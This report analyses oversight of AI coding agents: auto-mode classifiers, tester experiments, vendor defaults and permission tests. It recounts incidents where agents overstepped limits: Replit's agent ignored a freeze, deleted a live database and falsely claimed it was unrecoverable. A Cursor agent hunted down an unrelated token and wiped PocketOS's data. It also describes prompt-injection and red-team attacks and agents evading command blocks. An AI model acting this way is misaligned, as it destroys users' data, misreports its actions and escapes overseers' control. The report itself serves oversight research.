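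An earlier update changed control more subtly. According to Alders (2026), a version released on 1 July let the agent decide for itself and carry on if the user did not answer its question within 60 seconds, whereas previously it had waited for an answer. Alders's blog post, *Claude Code*, calls the change a "misfeature" and says the documentation mentioned it only afterwards. Since September, Claude Code has also put a time limit on one of its permission prompts, the warning about especially dangerous deletions in auto and bypass modes. If the user does not answer within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion, which delays the work but leaves the files in place.

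### How people used the prompts

Anthropic's main argument for the new default is that people had largely stopped reading the permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, according to the August announcement, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The 97% figure alone does not prove approval fatigue. If 99 of every 100 prompts were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. We can't use an approval rate to work out how often users catch dangerous actions unless we know how many of the actions were dangerous, and Anthropic agrees that most were probably routine. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that the same users push back when they have something substantial to consider. But rejecting a plan often means asking for a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well people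 spot danger either.

Settings files provide better evidence that people wanted fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly as permissive. (Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.) 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

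These users dropped a protective default that kept interrupting them, as the research on pensions and driver aids would predict. Manual mode was the safer default in principle, but a quarter of sessions began with almost no coverage, and in many others a broad allow rule let the most dangerous commands run without a prompt.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic paid a research company to run an experiment on how well people reviewed the prompts they did see. The company recruited 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

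In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

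| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both, so adding a tired person as a second check would help less than would be expected from the separate error rates.

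Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people rather than the same person before and after getting tired. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers chose at random when the command appeared. If they did not, people who worked through many prompts may have been less careful from the start.

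This is the kind of evidence that would support the rival view. The settings gave all 1,053 testers a chance to stop a dangerous command, and the prompt waited for an answer, but 910 let the command through. Even the early detection rate of 17% is so low that fatigue can explain only part of the failure, since most testers approved the command before they had seen many prompts.

The figure may not be the same in ordinary work. Anthropic commissioned a test of its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if something went wrong, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real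 ones can be harder to recognise, and the classifier also did a little worse on real cases in March, missing 17% compared with 11% here.

The test also compared only two arrangements, a prompt for every consequential action and no routine prompts at all. A third would have software approve routine actions and send doubtful ones to a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building such a system. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and anything sensitive went to a colleague through the messaging service Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out. People might pay more attention to a few well-chosen prompts than to hundreds of trivial ones, but Anthropic has published no test of that.

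### Flagged sessions and attacks by outside firms

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

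Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real code and real consequences, but users in those months chose auto mode themselves and may have chosen it for safer work. Vorwerck's interviews suggest that they do. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Severe accidents are more likely in that kind of work whatever the mode, so this pattern would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

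The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged for review. Suppose reviewers looked at 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto sessions. Then 6.3% would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 2.4% would mean 72 harmful auto sessions, so auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

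Two outside firms attacked the classifier directly. One of them, the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of all Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

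Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode contributed only a little to this result, because the models had learned to resist almost all of the attacks without it. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, the attacks succeeded on average just 0.09% of the time.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Willison describes an attack hidden in a project's instructions, which tell the agent to download model files before it runs the tests. The download tool steals all the data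 it can reach, yet running it looks like a normal step in the user's task. Willison would rather limit which data and tools an agent can reach, so that a successful attack does little damage.

### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

Anthropic does not present auto mode as a replacement for all human review. The August announcement advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The manual warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In March, Anthropic wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

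The default does not require users to follow this advice, so a developer who starts with a harmless bug fix and moves on to the live database an hour later has to remember to change the mode. The classifier helps by blocking production deployments and database migrations unless the user has clearly asked for them. But in March, the classifier most often made mistakes on actions that the user had asked for in general terms and that had unexpected effects.

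The customers in Vorwerck's article had mostly made their own exceptions. Zhou uses auto mode for all coding, but goes back to approving each step when Claude comments on colleagues' work. Engineers at Nuro also use deny rules for the most dangerous commands. Evan Magnussen, who manages the platform team at Garner Health, stopped auto mode from approving Slack messages and emails. Anthropic selected these companies, and their engineers know the settings unusually well. Users who never open the settings file get only Anthropic's exceptions.

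### Whether a classifier's check is human oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. The classifier's check does not meet this definition, because no person takes part in the decision. Anthropic describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver. A user watching the screen can still interrupt Claude, which is a weak form of veto control. But many commands finish before a user could read them, and Anthropic promotes auto mode for work that continues while nobody is watching. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

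Supporters can argue that this is still human oversight and that the person now acts at a better point in the process. The user sets the task, decides which systems the agent may trust, writes the deny rules and reviews the finished code. The classifier then keeps the agent within what the user asked for. Defenders of automatic air defence similarly argue that commanders exercise control by limiting where and when a weapon may fire. Supporters can add that the old prompts gave people little real control. When testers approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, their approval mainly establishes whom to blame afterwards, which is close to the illusion of control described by Gaube and colleagues.

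The weakness in this argument is that many users never set limits. They start Claude Code, accept the mode it opens in and leave the classifier's rules as they are, so the limits on the agent are Anthropic's. Those limits may be good, and are probably better than most users would write, but they leave Anthropic in control rather than the user. Anthropic can also change them, as it did with pushes to the main branch. Users who review the finished code do oversee the code, but their review comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database or leaking a password.

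Judging by the experiment, people in Manual mode would stop about 14 of 100 dangerous commands like those tested, while the classifier in auto mode would stop about 89. People would stop hardly any of the 11 that the classifier missed, because no prompt would appear. On this evidence, auto mode is the better choice for anyone who mainly wants to prevent damage. But it does not satisfy a law, contract or customer that requires a person to make the decision, however good the classifier becomes.

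A team can combine automatic review with human approval. Ask rules still force a prompt in auto mode, so an administrator can require a person's approval for every push of code to a shared server, for example, and leave the rest to the classifier. That would produce a handful of prompts a day, each about an important action. Someone has to write those rules, though, and according to the manual, they match a command only as written. If Claude runs the same command in a different form, the prompt may not appear.

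## What AI agent vendors document, and what their products do

A company deciding how to supervise an AI agent usually has to rely on the vendor's manual and terms of service, because it can't inspect the software. Two studies show how much those documents can leave out. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared vendors' manuals with their contracts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, changed the permission settings on commercial agents and watched what the agents did.

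### How Farrag and Saber compared the documents

Farrag and Saber archived 121 documents as they stood on 16 August 2026. Of these, 89 are manual pages for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Another 14 mostly describe controls on GitHub, the site where many developers store and review code, and these controls apply whichever agent wrote the code. The remaining 18 are policy documents, such as terms of service, from seven companies.

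They then followed a code change through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the code. The steps include creating, reviewing and approving a pull request, then merging it (adding the proposed changes to the project's main code). For each step they noted who may act, whose name goes on the action, who has to check it and what record remains. They also noted who is responsible for the result under each company's terms.

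Farrag made the first classifications alone. A second coder, who had not seen the answers, then repeated 25 decisions about checks and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement allowing for chance, was 0.81 for whether a check was compulsory (13 decisions) and 0.75 for who performed it (12 decisions). Those are good scores, but with so few decisions the true agreement could be much lower. Both disagreements concerned a single GitHub rule that the second coder could not find in the archive. The coder was right, because the archived link led to an error page.

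Claims that a manual left something out were less reliable. Farrag and Saber started with eight such claims, and readers who had not made them refuted five. A customer looking for the same information could easily miss it too.

### Who checks the agent's work, and whether they have to

Frameworks for AI oversight often use a single scale that runs from "in the loop" to "out of the loop". Farrag and Saber found a product that did not fit anywhere on this scale, so they split it into two questions: whether the product stops until a check has happened, and whether a person performs the check.

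| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| The product waits for the check | GitHub's automated workflows do not run on Copilot's pull requests until a user with write access approves them | Cursor's approval product can approve pull requests up to a risk level the customer has chosen, and withholds approval above it |
| The product does not wait | Anthropic advises users to review Claude's changes before merging them | Cursor's Bugbot reviews every pull request and flags problems, but does not hold anything back |

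Of these four examples, only GitHub's workflow rule guarantees that a person takes part, but that person can click to approve without reading the code. Rules like this raise coverage but don't directly affect the detection rate.

Some mechanisms are hard to classify. Claude Code's auto mode blocks merging a pull request that nobody has approved, and a person can lift the block. Farrag and Saber count this as a check by a person, although a model decides when to block.

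The vendors also treat merging differently. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, and GitHub does not let the user who requested one approve it. But GitHub offers "agent merge", in which a user tells a Copilot session to fix whatever is holding up a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. Cognition, which makes Devin, recommends human review before a merge but does not require it, while its hosted deployment feature requires the user's explicit approval for each deployment.

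### Six stated defaults out of fifteen

Farrag and Saber listed 18 mechanisms, 15 of which make the product wait for a check. Vendors state the default for six of those 15. For the other nine, Farrag and Saber inferred it from instructions to enable or select the mechanism, which suggest that it is off by default.

| How we know the default | Mechanism | Default |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor states it | Approval before GitHub runs workflows on the agent's code | On |
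| | Permission prompts before commands that change the system | On, but some modes remove them |
| | Ban on Copilot approving or merging its own pull requests | On |
| | Approval before Devin's hosted deployments | On wherever the feature is available |
| | Claude Code's blocks on unapproved merges and on production deployments (two mechanisms) | On in auto mode |
| Farrag and Saber inferred it | Six GitHub controls, including required approvals, review by the code's owners and required automated tests | Off |
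| | Approval of a plan before Claude Code or Cursor edits files | On only in plan mode |
| | Cursor's approval product and its merge queue (two mechanisms) | Off |

All six stated defaults are on, at least in some modes or for some customers, and all nine inferred ones are off until somebody chooses them. Vendors seem to mention the default when a protection is on and leave readers to work out when it is off. The reason may be innocent, since someone writing instructions for enabling a feature may think it obvious that the feature starts off. But a team that never opens the settings may have no rule requiring anyone to approve an agent's code, and the research on defaults suggests that many teams will leave things that way. (Off is not always the riskier position. While Cursor's approval product is off, it cannot approve anything.)

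No second coder checked the column of defaults. Farrag and Saber looked only at documents, although anyone could settle several of the nine cases by creating a new GitHub project and checking its settings. The total of 15 also includes four mechanisms that work only within a particular mode. Without them, 11 mechanisms remain, and vendors state the default for only three.

Thirteen of the 15 mechanisms can be switched on or off by customers or bypassed by users who have permission. GitHub calls the permission prompt a key safety mechanism for agents running on a user's own computer, and the same document describes an autopilot mode that removes it. If a project's rules about who may submit code stop Copilot from working, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the rules' bypass list. That may be sensible for one project, but it is a bypass in the same sense as those in process plants, and somebody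 should record the reason for it.

Even a stated default can soon be out of date. Farrag and Saber's August description of Claude Code's starting mode on Enterprise plans was no longer accurate by the end of September.

### Cursor's terms and its approval product

Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms, last updated on 13 August 2026, users are responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use and bear all the risks of using it. Under clause 1.7, users who turn on a feature that runs code without manual review are solely responsible for the result and for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place.

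Cursor also sells PR Routing & Approval, which can do the evaluating. It scores the risk of each pull request, applies the customer's approval policies and considers what AI reviewers have found. It can approve a request if the risk is low enough, but withholds approval when an AI reviewer has reported something that needs a person's attention. To guard against changes that rewrite its own rules, it judges them by the old rules or, failing that, requires a person to review them. Cursor warns that the product does not replace a full code review. But in 32 archived Cursor pages, Farrag and Saber found no general requirement that a person approve an agent's changes before they go into the main code.

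The terms and the product do not necessarily contradict each other. A manager who delegates a check can still be responsible for it. Farrag and Saber accept that a customer can likewise remain responsible for an evaluation that Cursor's software performs. Their objection is that the software records its decision as an ordinary approval, which does not show whether a person evaluated the code. None of Cursor's clauses mentions software that approves pull requests.

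Software was approving code long before AI agents. For about a decade, bots have merged routine updates under rules that people wrote in advance, for example when an update is minor and all the tests pass. Cursor's product instead assesses each change and issues the approval itself. Other vendors are following. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code review approve pull requests, and said this was off by default.

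Much of this argument relies on one page of Cursor's documentation, and Farrag and Saber did not test the product. They do not know how many customers use it, how high those customers set the risk limit, or how often the product approves something it should not.

GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate what the AI produces before using it. Farrag and Saber searched three GitHub documents that cover customers with volume licences and found no such duty. These customers are the most likely to run agents on a large scale. They may still have the duty under general law, or under Microsoft terms that the study did not collect. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms both include a duty to check.

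None of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine steps in the sense programmers use. The terms make the customer responsible for "output" in general, but don't specify who should check it, at which step or how.

### What the records show

GitHub's audit log lists what people and software have done in an organisation's projects. It records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it, and it has no field for what they examined. If a developer reads an agent's code carefully and merges it without submitting a review, no record of the reading exists.

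The log can mark an action as the work of an AI agent, but Farrag and Saber found nothing to confirm that it would mark an approval by one of Cursor's automations this way. The automations run under the account of the person who set them up until the team converts them to a shared account, so an approval that no person considered might appear under a person's name.

Products also differ in how they attribute an agent's work. When Copilot writes code, GitHub lists the agent as the author and the user as co-author. When Claude Code replies to a reviewer, the reply appears under the user's GitHub account, and only a label in the text shows that Claude wrote it.

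How long the records last varies widely:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to the code, pull requests and merges | No stated limit |
| Reviews and approvals in GitHub's audit log | 180 days |
| A workflow run that is waiting for approval | 30 days |
| Git events in the audit log, such as uploads of code | 7 days |

Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record cannot show who endorsed the change. That seems too strong, because the pull request has no stated expiry and its GitHub page normally shows who approved it. Peralta and colleagues, whom Farrag and Saber cite, relied on such records to study 717 pull requests by AI agents. Among the merged ones, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. But even a complete page shows only that somebody clicked or commented, not whether they read the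 code, and a missing comment does not prove that nobody read it.

### What five agents did when tested

Michael and Roesner, of the University of Washington, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent with a new account. Where the agent had permission settings, they gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder, asked it to perform a task, and repeated the task under each setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

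| Agent | What users could control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Each permission could be "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Prompts for access to files | Users could not take back access once they had given it |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Approval of every action that had a permission setting | Users could not approve actions in advance |
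| ChatGPT agent mode, which controls a remote browser | No permission settings | It used Gmail without asking |
| Codex, a coding agent | Prompts, with an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer was off by default |

The "Needs approval" result is the most troubling, because the setting did not make Claude ask for approval. The browser's log showed Claude's request to create the draft with a note that it needed no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They believe a language model was quietly controlling when approval was required. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request, but a chatbot's explanation of its own software is weak evidence. Anthropic might instead have exempted drafts as harmless.

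The action did little harm because the testers had asked for a draft, which stays in the account until someone sends it. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time could not choose that. Training would not have helped, because the user had understood the label correctly.

Claude Cowork's permission to delete files had the same weakness as a plant bypass with no time limit. A task with that permission stayed in the app's history and still had it if someone reopened the task, although a warning on the screen suggested that the permission would end when the user started a new task. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could remove the permission for good only through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app.

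ChatGPT's two modes provide some of the clearest evidence that settings affect oversight. ChatGPT had to ask before acting in Gmail in ordinary chat, but in agent mode it did some of the same things through its remote browser without ever asking. The mode was the only difference, since the user and the company were the same.

By contrast, Codex had a clearly labelled switch for its automatic reviewer, and users could turn the reviewer off at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in a session, so a user could not have the reviewer handle file edits while personally approving emails.

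These tests could cover only the interface because the software is closed. An agent that asks on one occasion may not ask on the next, so a few trials can't show how often a setting fails. The products have also changed since. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes defaults that apply to a whole account or workspace, so ordinary chat may no longer work as it did in June. Anthropic offers three modes for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome: the user approves each action, software reviews each action, or nothing checks the actions.

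Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 designs for user permissions, most of them from academic papers. The commercial agents mostly made users choose between constant prompts and a language model that decided for them. Twelve of the 21 designs enforce the user's rules with ordinary code or ask the user, rather than leaving the decision to a language model. None combines enforcement by ordinary code with rules that are both easy to write and formally precise, and only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

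### The current defaults of Codex and Cursor

Codex and Cursor both let an agent work freely inside a sandbox, a technical barrier that limits which files and websites the agent's commands can reach. They differ in who decides, by default, whether the agent can go outside it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* said in June 2026 that Codex could, by default, read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, but needed the user's approval to edit files elsewhere or use the internet. A newer page in Chinese, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), recommends starting with the same arrangement, which OpenAI calls "Ask for approval". The desktop app also offers automatic review and full access, but each appears in the permissions menu only after the user enables it in the settings.

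In Cursor's current default mode, Auto-review, a classifier decides which actions need the user's approval, according to Cursor's *Terminal integration*. Auto-review became the default in version 3.6, on 29 May 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users a mode called Ask Every Time. They can still get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist mode and leaving the list of pre-approved actions empty, but they have to know that this works.

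| | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands in the project | Run in the sandbox without asking | Run in the sandbox without asking, where possible |
| Internet access inside the sandbox | Off | Limited to a built-in list of common development sites |
| A command that needs to leave the sandbox | The user decides | A classifier decides |
| Agents in the cloud | Work in an isolated container, offline by default after setup | Work on their own machine and never ask for approval |

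When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. The user sees a prompt only if the agent determines that the blocked action still makes sense. In the default mode, a person therefore usually reviews an action only after the classifier and the agent reach different results. Users can change this with plain-English instructions, such as requiring their approval for every command that affects a cloud service.

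Cursor's page is not entirely clear about the product's default behavior. In the section on Auto-review, Cursor says that commands that cannot use the sandbox go to the classifier. Further down, it says that users will be asked for approval when a command runs outside the sandbox, without limiting this to other modes. The page also describes a protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically, but does not say whether it is on by default. A customer would have to test the product to settle both points.

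An administrator who is only choosing which models staff may use can also change how the company reviews its agents' commands. Cursor's classifier runs on small AI models, and blocking one of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku, can disable Auto-review for the whole team. Members then use Allowlist mode, which has no classifier.

Codex has a similar trap. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta. The document lists no default profile and advises customers to set one explicitly "for predictable behavior". If any configuration file still contains the older sandbox setting, Codex normally follows it and ignores the new default profile. An administrator could therefore set a strict new profile while the older, looser settings stayed in force.

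In its published configuration for its own use of Codex, OpenAI departs from the customer default by turning on automatic review, but it also requires the sandbox and restricts internet access. This is reasonable for a company with security specialists who maintain the other protections. A small firm that copied only the automatic review setting would lose the human check without gaining those protections.

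Agent skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that users can download, can also weaken oversight. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found a line that does so in about one in seventeen published skills.

Codex can record each approval or refusal and whether it came from the user or from the configuration. These records would fill some of the gaps that Farrag and Saber found in GitHub's log, but OpenAI leaves their export off by default. A company that wants them has to turn on the export before an incident occurs.

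## When AI agents destroyed data: what their permissions allowed

Michael and Roesner found gaps in agents' permission settings using test accounts. Companies have since found similar gaps in live systems. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies; part of a service at Amazon; and the database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The PocketOS case is the best documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company described it in detail.

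### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is a service where people build and run apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had been building an app this way for nine days and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

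Lemkin had imposed the freeze only by telling the agent about it in conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce it, and no mode in which he could discuss plans without letting the agent change anything. Each app also had a single database for both testing and live use, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined testing and live use shared a database, so Lemkin did not know what the agent could reach.

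The agent also wrote, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database. SaaStr got its data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against the guide.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" on 20 July, said it "should never be possible", and promised a refund and an internal review, NDTV reported. Replit then began giving each app separate development and production databases. Users got the change automatically, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, whereas Tesla owners had to find the single-pull option in a menu.

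According to Replit's current manual, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself. The agent can restructure the development database, and Replit applies those changes to the production database when the user publishes the app and approves them. Replit flags changes that could remove data, but if a table has been renamed and the user doesn't confirm the rename, its contents can still be lost. Replit also added a planning mode, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

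### PocketOS and the token for web domains

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that the agent searched for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single command that deleted the live database and its backups within nine seconds.

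Crane, PocketOS's founder, had given the agent safety rules. The one he quotes at length forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. That rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, although its purpose was obvious.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know it could also delete data. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones limited to a workspace or a project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make clear which to choose, and that "the path of least resistance" gave the token more access than the work required.

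Railway's default also depended on how the command was sent. A volume deleted through the website could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion command sent through the API took effect immediately. Someone who knew only the website would have expected time to undo a mistake. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. It also recovered PocketOS's data, after PocketOS had spent a Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails.

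Neither account reports whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. The Daily WTF argues that Cursor's manual was explicit about approval. Cursor requires it for every action through another company's tools unless users put those tools on an allow list, as teams like PocketOS do. However, the agent sent this command through the shell, so that part of the manual may not apply. Anyone who did see a prompt would have seen a command with an ID of letters and digits and nothing to indicate that the volume held live data.

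### Kiro and the engineer's access

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to a tool that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

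Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role (a set of access rights) had been misconfigured, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

In both accounts, the agent was working with an engineer's access and that access was too wide, but the accounts differ on which of these was the cause. Amazon's employees said that AI tools got the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but told the newspaper this was a "coincidence", and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

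Neither side has explained what the engineer asked Kiro to do or whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The engineer may have approved the deletion, allowed such actions in advance or switched the prompts off, and each would be a different mistake. A senior employee, speaking anonymously about two incidents, said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". This suggests nobody was approving individual steps, but it is only one person's account.

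The accounts also differ on an earlier outage, which employees linked to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first told the Financial Times that this incident had not affected a customer-facing service. It later said the claim that a second event had "impacted AWS" was entirely false. Both statements can be true only if an internal disruption does not count as an impact on AWS.

Amazon responded to the December incident by training staff and requiring peer review before anyone gets production access. A second person must therefore approve access for people as well as agents. TechTarget also saw the incident as a lack of peer review.

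### Instructions in words and permissions in software

Lemkin's freeze and Crane's rules were written instructions, which only shape what the model tries to do, as with Claude Code. The model may misread or neglect them while pursuing a task. Separate software, such as a database or an operating system, enforces permissions. It checks which account is requesting which action and refuses a forbidden one, however the model arrived at it. Crane wrote after the loss that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

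Even a small chance of ignoring an instruction adds up over a long job. If an agent violates an instruction with probability *q* each time it has an opportunity, and it has *n* independent opportunities, then

chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an agent breaks an instruction on average once in 1,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 opportunities is 63%. If it does so once in 10,000, the chance is still about 10%. The calculation assumes that opportunities are independent, which real ones are not, since an agent that has misunderstood a rule may break it repeatedly. But it shows why an instruction that has worked all week is weak protection for a live database.

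Software-enforced rules reliably protect data only if they cover every way an agent could change or delete it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found many cases in which an agent got around a rule by using a different command. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not block Python's delete function or the many other ways to remove a file. A restriction on the file or database itself, such as Replit's ban on changing the production database, applies whichever command the agent uses.

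### What 290 reports of harm have in common

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing users' files. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. GitHub issue pages supplied 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

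The researchers classified 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its work. One report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model's action did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| The model did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| A technical safeguard failed or did not fit the work | 147 |
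| The product's fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had approved all actions in advance | 80 |
| The prompt did not show what would happen | 31 |

In the 80 auto-approved cases, 28% of the reports, users had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once") to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This share does not show that auto-approval is more dangerous. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began in bypass mode in mid-2026, so a similar share of reports would be unsurprising even if the mode made no difference. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period. The reports can show how harm happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because people tend to publish disasters and not near misses.

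The 31 cases with uninformative prompts are a problem for approval control even when users pay attention. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Codex showed one user a long line of shell code and offered to stop asking about that type of command. The user could have refused, so the action counts towards coverage, but they could not tell what they were approving.

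In a case from September 2026, a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it treated links to folders elsewhere as ordinary folders and followed them into live files. The evidence is thin because it all comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

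In reports that mentioned recovery, 40% of the losses were permanent. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose that people review what an agent has changed instead of the commands it is about to run. Their system, YoloFS, sets the agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and asks in advance only about sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. Agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of the 11 tasks that involved it, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to decide on. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

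A tired user can still accept a list of changes without reading it. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's computer, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database on Railway's servers.

### How developers decide what to check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people who use these agents at work how they handle permission requests (*Let the Agent Do It?*, October 2026). They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, grouped the answers by theme, and turned the common themes into a survey that 115 others completed. The 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about those requests.

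Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. How closely they checked depended on the situation:

| Situation | What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A request to write, delete or gain higher privileges | Check it more carefully | 77% |
| Important or risky work | Oversee the agent more closely | 70% |
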